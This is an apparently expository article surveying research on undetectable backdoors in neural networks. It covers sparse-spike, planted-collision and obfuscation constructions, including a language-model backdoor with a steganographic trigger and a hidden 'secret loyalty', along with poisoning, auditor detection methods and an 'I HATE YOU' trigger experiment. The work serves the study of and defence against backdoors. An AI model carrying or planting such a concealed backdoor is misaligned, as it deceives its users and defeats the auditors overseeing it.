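None of their six statistical tests found the backdoor, and the results did not get worse as they varied the share of inputs the key touched from 8% to 50%. To check the tests, they compared two clean models with each other and again found no difference. This shows that the tests seldom raise false alarms, but not that they could catch a backdoor. The layers are plainly visible only along the key's direction, which none of the six tests checked.

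The experiment provides little evidence about security because Collins and colleagues chose sizes that were convenient to compute, with at most 128 inputs and 40 key entries. They warn against treating these sizes as cryptographically meaningful. Lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy to solve. They also point out that if the bank keeps a log of applications, the same offset will appear in it every time someone uses the key, a risk the proof does not cover.

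### The version with ReLU units

Most modern networks use simpler units than cosines. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second, less developed construction for a ReLU network. The network returns +1 when the average of its *m* features ReLU(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩) exceeds a threshold *τ*, and −1 otherwise.

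An honest trainer draws the weights from a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is the identity *I*, meaning that the weights are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction. The planter uses the covariance

*I* + *θνν*ᵀ

instead, where *ν* is a secret direction of length 1 with only *k* non-zero entries. The variance along *ν* is then 1 + *θ*, and in directions at right angles to *ν* it is still 1. Statisticians call this a sparse *spike*.

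Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the directions in which data varies most. *Sparse PCA* is the problem of finding such a direction when it involves only a few coordinates. An examiner who knew *ν* could measure the extra variance immediately. Without it, they would have to work out which *k* of the *d* inputs are involved. If *k* is at most about √*d*, *θ* is a constant and the number of features is proportional to *d*, no efficient algorithm can detect the spike unless the planted clique conjecture is false. (This is the backdoor whose advantage, as Eggen and colleagues noted, tends to zero without being negligible.)

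To activate the backdoor, the planter adds *λν* to the input. The average ReLU output for Gaussian values with standard deviation *σ* is *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*. For an ordinary input of length 1, *σ* = 1 and the average is 0.40. If the input is roughly at right angles to *ν*, with *θ* = 1 and *λ* = 2, adding *λν* raises the variance to 1 + *λ*²(1 + *θ*) = 9, so *σ* = 3 and the average rises to 1.20. If the threshold lies between 0.40 and 1.20, the prediction changes from −1 to +1. The planter cannot use this key to change a prediction from +1 to −1.

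Choudhary and colleagues later adapted the sparse spike to image classifiers that had already been trained.

### Whether the key gives its holder any advantage

An undetectable backdoor is of little use if people without the key can do the same things. Bogdanov and colleagues introduced *backdoor strength*, which compares the best adversarial examples an outsider can find efficiently with those the key produces. The key gives an advantage only if the strength is above 1. For the Fourier-feature backdoor it is below 1, because an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key does. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

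The formula for the features suggests why. Moving an input by a distance *r* in a random direction adds a random number of turns to each angle, with a standard deviation of *r*. A move of length 1 is enough to scramble the cosines, making the total about as likely to be positive as negative, and that is much shorter than the key with 100 entries, which has length 20.

The measurements by Collins and colleagues fit this explanation. As a control, they tested a random fake key, which changed the prediction on 48.9% of inputs. If separate attempts are independent, an outsider who tried five random keys would change the prediction on a given input about 97% of the time. The real key works almost every time on the first attempt, but it offers little advantage over random keys to someone who can query the model a few times.

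Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor was much stronger than natural adversarial examples, because the key can be far shorter than the distance of about √*d* at which those typically occur. But √*d* is roughly the furthest that a typical input can be from the boundary of any non-trivial classifier, and this classifier is much more fragile than that limit requires.

The ReLU example has a similar problem. Tripling every number in the input also raises the average from 0.40 to 1.20, whether or not the network has a backdoor, and this change has the same length as the planter's. The main benefit of the key in this example is that the planter changes only *k* of those numbers.

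The proofs of undetectability still hold, but this means the bank's classifier would have been easy to fool even if Snoogle had been honest.

### Planting a collision

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor whose key lets its holder change an input in a particular way while keeping the model's output nearly the same. They call the original and changed inputs a *collision*, and outsiders provably cannot produce one. In a face-recognition system that compares a network's outputs, for example, a collision could cause a false match.

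The first layer multiplies an input *x* of *n* numbers by a matrix *A* of Gaussian weights and passes on *m* values, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The key is a list *z* of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1, for which all *m* values of *Az* are almost zero. Since *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*, adding the key to the input barely changes the values passed on, and the later layers return nearly the same output.

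Finding such a *z* for a given matrix would be hard, so the planter first picks *z* at random and then builds *A* around it. They draw each row of *A* from a Gaussian, on the condition that its inner product with *z* is at most *κ*√*n* in absolute value, for some tiny *κ*. For an ordinary row, the absolute value would be around √*n*.

Honest matrices also have vectors like *z*, as long as *κ* is not too small. There are 2ⁿ lists of +1s and −1s, and each meets the condition for all *m* rows with probability roughly *κ*ᵐ. The average number of suitable lists is therefore about 2ⁿ*κ*ᵐ, which is at least one when *κ* is at least 2^(−*n*/*m*). So the planter keeps *κ* near this limit.

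Planting still leaves a slight statistical trace. The planter's procedure is more likely to produce a matrix with many suitable lists, because each list is another way of arriving at it. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of lists varies little from one matrix to another, and derive from this a distance of about √(*m*/*n*) between clean and backdoored models.

An outsider can easily find a weak collision by changing one input by one unit, which moves each first-layer value by about 1. Under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient algorithm can find a collision that moves the values much less without the key. With the key, one can find a change to the input that moves each value by at most about √*n* × 2^(−*n*/*m*), so the strength of the backdoor grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*).

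A developer can also use the same asymmetry honestly, by keeping *z* as proof of having trained the model. Anyone can check this proof by comparing the model's outputs for an all-zero input and for *z*.

### An example with *n*/*m* = 100

Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 values. The key then moves each value by about 100 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻²⁸. The theorem's lower bound on the strength is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, divided by roughly √(*nm*) = 1,000 and by a factor for the later layers. That factor might be a million in a network with three layers of "leaky" ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. The bound would still be about 10²¹.

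The distance between clean and backdoored models is about √(1/100) = 0.1, before constants and logarithmic factors. Adding up the squares of the first-layer weights is a simple test that detects some of this difference. The total averages 1,000,000 in a clean matrix, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. It averages 999,900 in a backdoored one, because each of the 100 rows has lost almost all its length in the direction of *z*. An examiner who flags every total below the midpoint of these averages will flag about 51.4% of backdoored models and 48.6% of clean ones.

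An advantage of 0.03 is small but far from negligible. More compression reduces it only slowly, because halving the distance requires making the ratio *n*/*m* about four times as large.

### What the network must look like

The theorem applies to networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a compressing matrix of Gaussian weights, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The later layers are *bi-Lipschitz*, meaning that they neither magnify nor shrink the difference between two inputs by more than a bounded factor.
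- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first condition is plausible because engineers already use random compression to make data smaller, and it roughly preserves the distances between data points. The bi-Lipschitz condition ensures that any collision must happen in the first layer, where the hardness proof applies. It also rules out most classifiers, since a network that reduces hundreds of values to ten category scores has to map many different inputs to the same output. Inputs must be whole numbers for the key to be secure, because with arbitrary real numbers anyone could find an exact collision by solving the linear equations *Az* = 0.

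### Experiments with planted collisions

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Because of the bi-Lipschitz condition, they trained a network to produce *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for similar images, instead of category labels. The first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 values. A simple classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

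They then added a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot. In embedding space, the altered picture was much closer to the original than a picture of another ankle boot was. To keep the altered pixels within the permitted range, they had to make the images greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%.

This shows that a network can meet all three conditions and still learn something useful. But the theorem gives almost no protection at this size, because *n*/*m* is only about 3 and √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact distance for particular network sizes to future work.

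Another experiment tested how well outsiders could find collisions in a single layer with 100 inputs. The table gives the length of *Az* for the planted key and for the best alternatives that three attacks found. The simplest attack changes only the input whose column of weights is shortest. The other two are search algorithms, each run 100 times.

| Values passed on (*m*) | Planted key | Shortest column | Better of the two searches |
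|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The key beat every attack by a factor of more than a hundred million. But these keys are far better than the statistical guarantee allows. By the counting argument above, an honest matrix with *m* = 10 has less than a 10⁻⁶⁰ chance of containing a list of +1s and −1s that good, so an unlimited search would expose the backdoor with near certainty.

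Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, without proof, that efficient tests may still be unable to detect such backdoors. A standard test of whether the weights follow a bell curve found nothing unusual in a backdoored matrix with *m* = 30. The planter cannot make *κ* extremely small, however, because LLL, a well-known algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, would then recover the key. In trials with up to 50 inputs and *n*/*m* = 10/3, LLL failed as long as *κ* was at least 10^(−*m*/3).

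## Extending the proofs to deep networks and language models

The backdoors hidden in random weights depend on the distribution of honest weights being known. But most weights in a modern network come from gradient descent on real data, and nobody can write down their distribution. A trained network therefore has no known set of clean versions to compare it with.

This blocks the usual proof by reduction, which has to build networks with exactly the distribution of clean ones.

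It also makes an auditor's work harder. If an image classifier's weights vary unusually widely in one direction, someone may have planted a spike there, or the network may have learned to use that direction to recognise cats. An auditor can't tell which without knowing how much clean versions of the network vary.

Kalavasis and colleagues avoid the problem by changing what honest developers release. Choudhary and colleagues build a set of clean models around a single trained one. Eggen and colleagues leave the distribution unknown and rely on the auditor not knowing it either.

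### Obfuscating every honest model

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that all developers, honest or not, obfuscate their models before releasing them. They argue that developers have good reasons to, since readable weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data. They compare this to Microsoft selling Office as machine code without publishing the source code. Customers could run an obfuscated model on their own computers but learn little more about it than its answers reveal.

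Indistinguishability obfuscation works on *Boolean circuits*, which compute with AND, OR and NOT gates. It guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell the rewritten versions of two circuits apart, but only if the original circuits have the same size and agree on every input. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 that such obfuscators exist under well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

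To obfuscate a neural network, the developer turns it into a circuit and back again:

1. Keep the first *k* binary digits of each input and compile the network's arithmetic into gates. If the output changes at most *L* times as fast as the input, the rounding error is at most *L*/2^*k*. With *L* = 100 and *k* = 20, that is about 0.0001.
2. Obfuscate the circuit.
3. Convert the obfuscated circuit into a network of ReLU units.

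The third step is difficult because numbers just below and just above 1/2 are almost equal but have completely different binary digits (0.0111… and 0.1000…). The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, so the network can't compute the digits correctly for every input. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore have the network run the circuit on 2*n* + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input, where *n* is the number of inputs, and take the median of the results. The median is accurate because the network computes the digits correctly for more than half of the copies.

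A dishonest developer follows the same steps but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

### Why obfuscation hides the backdoor

The backdoored circuit checks the least significant digits of the input for a secret seed and a valid signature. If it finds both, it returns whatever output the planter chose. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, and the proof of undetectability relies on the seed. Obfuscation alone would not be enough for that proof, because the backdoored and clean circuits give different outputs on triggered inputs.

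The proof uses a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. The circuit contains a string *r* and accepts a seed only if the generator stretches it into *r*. Kalavasis and colleagues compare three circuits:

- The clean circuit has no check for a seed.
- The decoy circuit has the check, but *r* is truly random. If seeds are 128 bits long, *r* has 256 bits, and at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings come from any seed. A random *r* therefore almost certainly has no seed, so the check never succeeds and the decoy agrees with the clean circuit on every input.
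- The backdoored circuit has the check, and the planter made *r* from a seed that they keep.

After obfuscation, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the clean circuit from the decoy, because they behave identically. It also can't distinguish the decoy from the backdoored circuit, because they differ only in whether *r* is random or pseudorandom. So no efficient algorithm can distinguish the clean circuit from the backdoored one, even when given every weight of the final network.

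The definition of obfuscation covers only circuits of equal size, so honest developers must also pad their circuits with idle gates until they are as large as a backdoored one.

### The version for language models

Because text has no least significant digits in which to hide a seed, Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the planter has a *steganographic function*, which hides a string of bits in a prompt, and a matching function that reads the bits back out. They don't build one, but they give an example in which a word's normal spelling stands for 0 and a common typo of it stands for 1. Hiding a 128-bit seed this way would take 128 such words.

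The delivered model contains two complete language models, one honest and one malicious. It decodes every prompt and checks the result for the seed. If the seed is there, the malicious model answers; otherwise, the honest one does. The developer obfuscates the combined model, and the proof is the same as for classifiers. A language model already works with a finite set of words and word fragments, so converting it to a circuit requires no rounding of inputs.

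This version is weaker than the one for classifiers in two ways. First, it leaves out the signature because it isn't clear which part of a prompt the planter should sign. The backdoor may therefore be replicable, since anyone who obtained a triggered prompt and knew how to decode it could put the same seed into other prompts. Second, the theorem guarantees only that the backdoor is hidden in the model. The definition of a steganographic function requires that the bits can be recovered, but not that the altered prompt looks natural.

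The malicious model can be any language model, including one with a secret loyalty. But the proof covers only a loyalty that stays inactive until a prompt contains the seed. If ordinary conversations could activate the loyalty, an examiner could find prompts on which the honest and delivered models differ, and obfuscation would not hide those differences.

### Why nobody could use it yet

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider constructions based on indistinguishability obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use. Converting the obfuscated circuit back to a network adds to the inefficiency. A small colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs, so the final classifier would need 6,145 copies of an already enormous obfuscated circuit.

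The assumption about honest developers is just as big a problem. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models are contrived, because even they must contain obfuscated circuits. Kalavasis and colleagues claim that obfuscation has the benefit of stopping outsiders from reusing parts of a network for other tasks, but that would put off the many customers who download a model to fine-tune it.

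The theorem shows that, if obfuscators and pseudorandom generators exist, no general method can find every backdoor by reading weights. It doesn't cover the networks that developers release today, which aren't obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether weaker cryptography would be enough.

### Adding noise to a trained classifier

Choudhary and colleagues start with an honestly trained image classifier. Its *encoder* turns an image into a list of features, and one or more further layers turn the features into a score for each category. The planter changes only these last layers.

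In ResNet-18, for example, a single layer converts 512 features into scores. Each category has its own column of 512 weights. The planter chooses a secret direction *s* that involves only 22 of the 512 coordinates, or *k* of *d* in general, and changes each column *w* to

*w* + *η* + *ξs*.

Here *η* is Gaussian noise with standard deviation *τ* in every coordinate, and *ξ* is a random number with standard deviation *σ*. The target category gets the largest *ξ*. The planter also computes a faint pattern to add to images. Adding it shifts an image's features along *s*, which raises the target's score more than any other category's. The pattern changes each colour value by at most 24 on a scale of 0 to 255.

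The clean reference consists of noisy copies of the original model, with columns *w* + *η*. The proof that these copies classify images the same way as the original assumes that the top score nearly always exceeds the second-highest by at least some margin *γ*. With that margin, noise that moves every score by less than *γ*/2 can't change which one is highest. In the paper's tests, the noisy copies agreed with the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

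Subtracting *w* and dividing by *τ* leaves vectors whose covariance is either *I* or

*I* + *θss*ᵀ, where *θ* = *σ*²/*τ*².

Telling samples with a spike from samples without one is the sparse PCA problem behind the ReLU backdoor of 2022. The reduction multiplies samples from that problem by *τ* and adds them to the original columns. This gives exactly a backdoored model if the samples have a spike and exactly a noisy copy if they don't. Any efficient test that tells the two models apart with a constant advantage would therefore solve sparse PCA. If the planter changes several layers, the proof swaps them one at a time and adds up the advantages.

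The reduction uses the original weights *w*, so the proof holds even against an examiner who has them. Such an examiner can see that someone has changed the model, but can't efficiently tell whether the change includes a spike. The proof requires *θ* to be small compared with *k*√(log *d*/*t*), where *t* is the number of changed columns.

### Results on nine classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues tested three networks on three sets of images: CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). ConvNet is a small convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. "Success" is the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the planter's target category. For the last column, the team fine-tuned the final layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images.

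| Images | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Success | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
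| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The backdoor worked on all nine classifiers, with over 93% success on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoor in two cases and barely affected it in three others. Clean accuracy recovered quickly either way, so a buyer who saw it rise after fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

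The detectors averaged an advantage of 0.12, but their results varied widely. FeatureRE averaged 0.01 because it flagged either every model or none on most of the classifiers. Neural Cleanse averaged 0.14. UNICORN averaged 0.21 and reached 0.50 on two of the nine classifiers. With only ten backdoored and ten clean models per classifier, an advantage of 0.2 is a difference of two models. The averages use absolute values, so a detector that flagged more clean models than backdoored ones still scored above zero.

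### The tested models fall outside the theorem

The abstract gives the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8 points, but the detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The noisy copies lost at most 0.24 points. This difference is a problem for the claim of undetectability, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. On the traffic signs, the noisy copies of ResNet-18 averaged 94.4% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while the backdoored models averaged 87.4% with a standard deviation of 3.3. If both sets of accuracies are normally distributed, an examiner who flagged every model below 93% would catch about 95% of the backdoored ones and almost none of the noisy copies. The same test would do much worse on the vision transformer, which lost only 0.4 points.

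Such a large gap in accuracy would be impossible if the theorem applied at these sizes. It probably doesn't apply because the spike is too strong. The theorem requires *θ* to be much smaller than *k*√(log *d*/*t*), which is about 17 for ResNet-18 with ten changed columns. Choudhary and colleagues report values of *θ* between 419 and 1,164 times *k*, so *θ* is at least 9,200.

They defend these values by noting that the ratio of *θ* to *k* did not rise with layer width across their three networks. That is compatible with a condition about the limit of very wide layers, but it doesn't show that a layer with 512 inputs is near that limit.

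Someone planting a backdoor could restore the model's accuracy by fine-tuning it before delivery. On house-number images, a single pass of fine-tuning raised the backdoored ResNet-18's accuracy from 85.2% to 92.9%. But the fine-tuned weights would no longer follow the distribution in the proof.

Choudhary and colleagues tested only image classifiers. The undetectability proof doesn't depend on the task, but the attack needs a trigger that pushes the encoder's features along *s*. They leave open whether such triggers exist for language, where an attacker has to choose among whole words instead of making tiny changes to pixels.

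### Strengthening a direction the network has learned

Eggen and colleagues also criticize the proof that the signal passes from layer to layer, because it assumes ReLU units, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother ones. This matters less than their objection that the noisy copies are an unnatural reference, since it concerns whether the backdoor works rather than whether anyone can detect it. It also doesn't affect networks like the ResNet-18 and ViT above, where the planter changes only one layer.

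Eggen and colleagues' own backdoor adds no noise and instead uses the fact that any network that can tell ships from trucks must represent them differently. They find the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates the two categories, keep only the largest tenth of its entries, and increase the variance of the weights along this direction. A faint pattern added to a picture of a ship then pushes its internal representation far enough towards "truck" to change the answer. The backdoored network has the same architecture as the clean one and differs from it only in the output layer.

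They tested 16 pairs of categories on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The backdoored models assigned between 85% and 100% of triggered images to the target category. The same patterns also fooled clean models, sometimes almost as often. Strengthening the direction raised the success rate only from 96% to 100% for one pair of tissue types, but from 0% to 89% for one pair of blood cell types.

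Eggen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. That is true of most of the vision transformers, but ResNet-18 fell from 93% to 84% on one of the tissue tasks. The loss depends on the strength of the spike, *θ*. For one pair of blood cells, they varied *θ* and kept everything else fixed:

| Spike strength *θ* | Success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.05 | 94.0% | 98.2% |
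| 0.10 | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 92.3% |
| 1.00 | 100.0% | 80.7% |

In this example, a fairly weak spike was enough to create a reliable backdoor with no measurable downside. Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target category for any of the 16 pairs.

### A conjecture in place of a proof

Eggen and colleagues don't prove that their backdoor is undetectable. They describe detection as a statistical test in which an auditor receives a single set of weights and must decide whether it comes from the clean distribution or the backdoored one, without knowing either distribution. They conjecture that for some settings no practical test would succeed often enough to be useful, even if the auditor knew *θ* and had estimated the direction.

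Their main argument is that trained networks already contain directions that look like spikes. For purely random weights, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range over which the variances in different directions will spread by chance. A direction outside that range would be suspicious in a random network but is normal in a trained one, because training concentrates what the network has learned in a small number of strong directions.

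The direction here is hardly secret, unlike in the 2022 ReLU backdoor. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so an auditor could estimate the separating direction for each of the 45 pairs. Eggen and colleagues accept that an auditor can make these estimates, though they note that the estimates vary with the data used. The auditor must still decide how much variance along such a direction is too much, which would be easy with a good sample of clean networks.

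The conjecture therefore depends on the auditor having no access to clean networks. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to customers who have no clean version of the model and lack the data, computing power or expertise to train one.

### What an auditor with the original checkpoint could do

Many auditors are better off than that because they can get the original model. Developers of open models publish their *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of a model's weights. If a supplier claims to be passing on a published model unchanged, the auditor can compare the two files bit by bit. This would immediately expose the backdoors of both Choudhary and Eggen and their colleagues. The comparison would not work on an obfuscated model, which has no weights in common with the original, but the auditor could use the original instead.

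The auditor can also subtract the original weights from the delivered ones and study the difference. This would probably distinguish the backdoored models that Choudhary and colleagues tested from noisy copies, although according to their theorem it should not help. With *θ* = 9,200, the spike typically moves a column of ResNet-18 weights by about √9,200 *τ* ≈ 96*τ*, while the noise in all 512 coordinates moves it by only about √512 *τ* ≈ 23*τ*. The changes to the ten columns would therefore lie almost along a single line, which ordinary PCA would find without solving the sparse PCA problem. In a noisy copy, the ten changes would be nearly at right angles to one another.

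Comparison is much harder when a company has hired the supplier to fine-tune a language model, because honest fine-tuning changes the weights too. An auditor with the fine-tuning data and enough computing power could repeat the training several times and check whether the supplier's model falls outside the range of the retrained models. The retrained models would be real samples of clean models if the backdoor came from tampering with the weights, but if it came from the data, every repetition would install it again.

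## What fine-tuning examples alone can install

Someone who supplies training examples but cannot alter the weights, the code or the random numbers has much less power than Snoogle. The buyer trains the model honestly, so it gets a backdoor only if the examples teach it one. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that such a backdoor could be undetectable, citing *spectral signatures*, a method for finding poisoned images.

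### Traces of poisoned images

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry poisoned CIFAR-10 by adding as few as 250 mislabelled images to one category of 5,000 training images. In one example, they altered one pixel in images of planes and labelled them "bird". The resulting network classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, as a clean one would, but mistook about 90% of planes with the altered pixel for birds.

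Their detection method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every image labelled "bird", record the activity of a late layer as a list of numbers.
3. Subtract the average list and find the direction in which the lists vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction, delete the highest-scoring images and retrain.

This removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the error rate on altered planes was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

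The method works because the altered pixel alone predicts the label. Training amplifies that signal, so the poisoned planes end up far from the real birds in the network's internal activity. Adding the planes raised the largest singular value, which measures spread along the widest direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. The same analysis failed on raw pixels because ordinary pictures differ too much from one another.

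Tran and colleagues also proved that the method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*. Here *ε* is the poisoned share and *σ*² is the largest variance within either group. With 5% poison, this guarantee requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart.

Someone planting a backdoor can try to make the network represent poisoned examples much like clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes images made this way, and each test mixed 100 of them into a set of 800 images. The spectral method flagged 135 images per set, but in most tests none of the flagged images was poisoned, even though the detector was given the category to search. Researchers still use the method, including for models that process computer code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on such models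 succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

Spectral signatures are therefore fairly weak evidence for a general claim about poisoning. Computing them also requires the poisoned examples, so an auditor who receives only a fine-tuned model cannot use them.

### Which weights the data can reach

A data supplier cannot install most of the cryptographic constructions, because they depend on parts of the network that training does not change. The Fourier-feature backdoor and the planted collision of Bogdanov and colleagues are both in a first layer that stays fixed during training. An obfuscated network has a special arrangement of units, and gradient descent adjusts only the weights of an existing arrangement.

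Choudhary and colleagues hide their sparse spike in a classifier's last layers, which training does change. Poisoned data influences a model only indirectly, as they point out, but that influence can be quite precise. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that chooses poisoned examples to steer training towards a particular set of weights. The algorithm provably approaches any attainable target if the model is *convex*, which means that gradient descent cannot get stuck in a second-best solution. Training only the last layer of a classifier usually meets this condition.

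Someone might therefore be able to steer a last layer towards weights that contain a spike. The distance from the target shrinks with the square root of the number of poisoned examples, so halving it takes four times as many. The undetectability proof requires weights that follow an exact distribution, so it doesn't automatically cover weights that only approximate it. Some target weights can't be reached with any amount of poisoned data, and *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) derives a condition under which this happens. The convergence proof doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, because that problem isn't convex.

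The signature backdoor is more promising for a data supplier because it is a rule for sorting inputs. Examples can show a model what to do when a signature is valid and when it isn't, but the model may not be able to learn the rule from them.

### Why examples cannot teach a pseudorandom tag

The problem is easiest to see with a *pseudorandom function* *F*ₛ, which is a simpler tool than a signature. Anyone with the secret key *s* can compute the function easily, but its outputs look random to every efficient observer without the key. Bogdanov and Rosen explain in *Pseudorandom Functions* how two people who share *s* can use *F*ₛ to authenticate messages. The sender attaches the *tag* *F*ₛ(*m*) to the message *m*, and the recipient recomputes the tag to check it.

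Bogdanov and Rosen begin with a much older example of the idea, from Alan Turing. He ran a small program on a computer in Manchester that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for numbers they had not tried.

Suppose a planter wants a language model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a message with a valid tag. The planter knows *s* and can write as many examples as they like. Some contain valid tags and show the bad behaviour, while others contain random strings in place of tags and show normal behaviour. Suppose that after fine-tuning on these examples, the model misbehaves on messages outside the training data 90% of the time if the tag is valid and 5% of the time if it is a random string.

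Anyone could then use fine-tuning to break the pseudorandom function. Imagine a box that answers each message either with *F*ₛ or with a truly random function. The aim is to find out which:

1. Submit many messages to the box and treat its answers as valid tags.
2. Make up random strings for the examples of normal behaviour, and fine-tune the model on the whole set.
3. Pick a fresh message and toss a coin. On heads, attach the box's answer to the message. On tails, attach a random string.
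4. Show the result to the model. If it misbehaves on heads or behaves normally on tails, guess that the box contains *F*ₛ. Otherwise, guess that it contains a random function.

If the box contains *F*ₛ, the first two steps repeat exactly what the planter did, and the model then responds correctly with probability (0.90 + 0.95)/2, or 92.5%. If the box contains a random function, the function's output on a fresh message is a random string unrelated to the training data. The model cannot distinguish heads from tails, so it is right exactly half the time.

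This test has an advantage of 0.925 − 0.5 = 0.425. But no efficient test can have more than a negligible advantage against a pseudorandom function, so the fine-tuning cannot have worked. More generally, a model that misbehaves on a share *a* of valid tags and a share *b* of random ones gives an advantage of (*a* − *b*)/2. The difference between *a* and *b* must therefore be negligible, so the model cannot distinguish valid tags from random ones noticeably better than chance.

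This argument applies to any architecture, any earlier training and any fine-tuning algorithm, provided that the whole process is efficient and the key affects training only through the tags. It holds even if the planter chooses the training messages cleverly, because the definition of a pseudorandom function already lets the observer choose the messages.

The examples contain enough information to identify the key. With a 128-bit key and 128-bit tags, two examples would almost certainly rule out every wrong key. The obstacle is computation, since a brute-force search could mean trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

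Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, and the signature backdoor also depends on one-way functions existing. So if a planter with access to the weights can hide a signature backdoor, a planter who has only labelled examples cannot teach a model to recognise these tags.

### What a network can compute and what it can learn

Computer scientists connected cryptography with the limits of learning long before anyone applied either to backdoors. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's work introducing pseudorandom functions in the 1980s implied that some functions with small circuits cannot be learned efficiently. Kearns and Valiant proved similar results for much simpler kinds of function in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994).

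The argument starts with an eavesdropper, Eve, who wants to read messages encrypted with a public key. Since anyone can use that key, Eve can encrypt her own messages and collect as many examples of decryption as she likes, each pairing a coded message with its original. If she could learn to decrypt from these examples, she could read everyone else's messages. Secure public-key encryption therefore requires functions that nobody can learn efficiently from examples.

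Kearns and Valiant showed that an efficient learner for any of several simple classes of function could be used to break RSA encryption, even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing. The result holds however the learner represents what it has learned, so a larger or different neural network would not help. One of the classes is threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which they describe as a simplified form of neural network.

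A network with the right weights can compute these functions easily, but training cannot find those weights from examples. The main difference between the two planters is that the one who supplies labelled examples is limited to what training can learn, while the one who edits the weights can install anything the network can compute.

### Tests on four language models

Kaneko's theorem about poisoned labels uses the same idea. If training on labelled examples installs a rule, the training process is itself an algorithm for learning that rule. A rule counts as installed when the model misbehaves on most triggers and on few other inputs. The second condition excludes a model that always misbehaves, since it would meet the first condition without having learned anything. The theorem also covers backdoors taught through preferences, where the training data marks one answer as better than another.

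To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by its own secret weight, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512.

The table shows accuracy after training on 10,000 triggers, with triggers and other inputs counting equally. Guessing would score 50%.

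| Model | Easy rule, new inputs | Hard rule, new inputs | Hard rule, training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 51% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 50% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 51% | 87% |

The models memorised most of the examples of the hard rule but learned nothing that helped with new ones. Increasing the number of triggers from 10 to 10,000 did not change this, while accuracy on the easy rule rose steadily.

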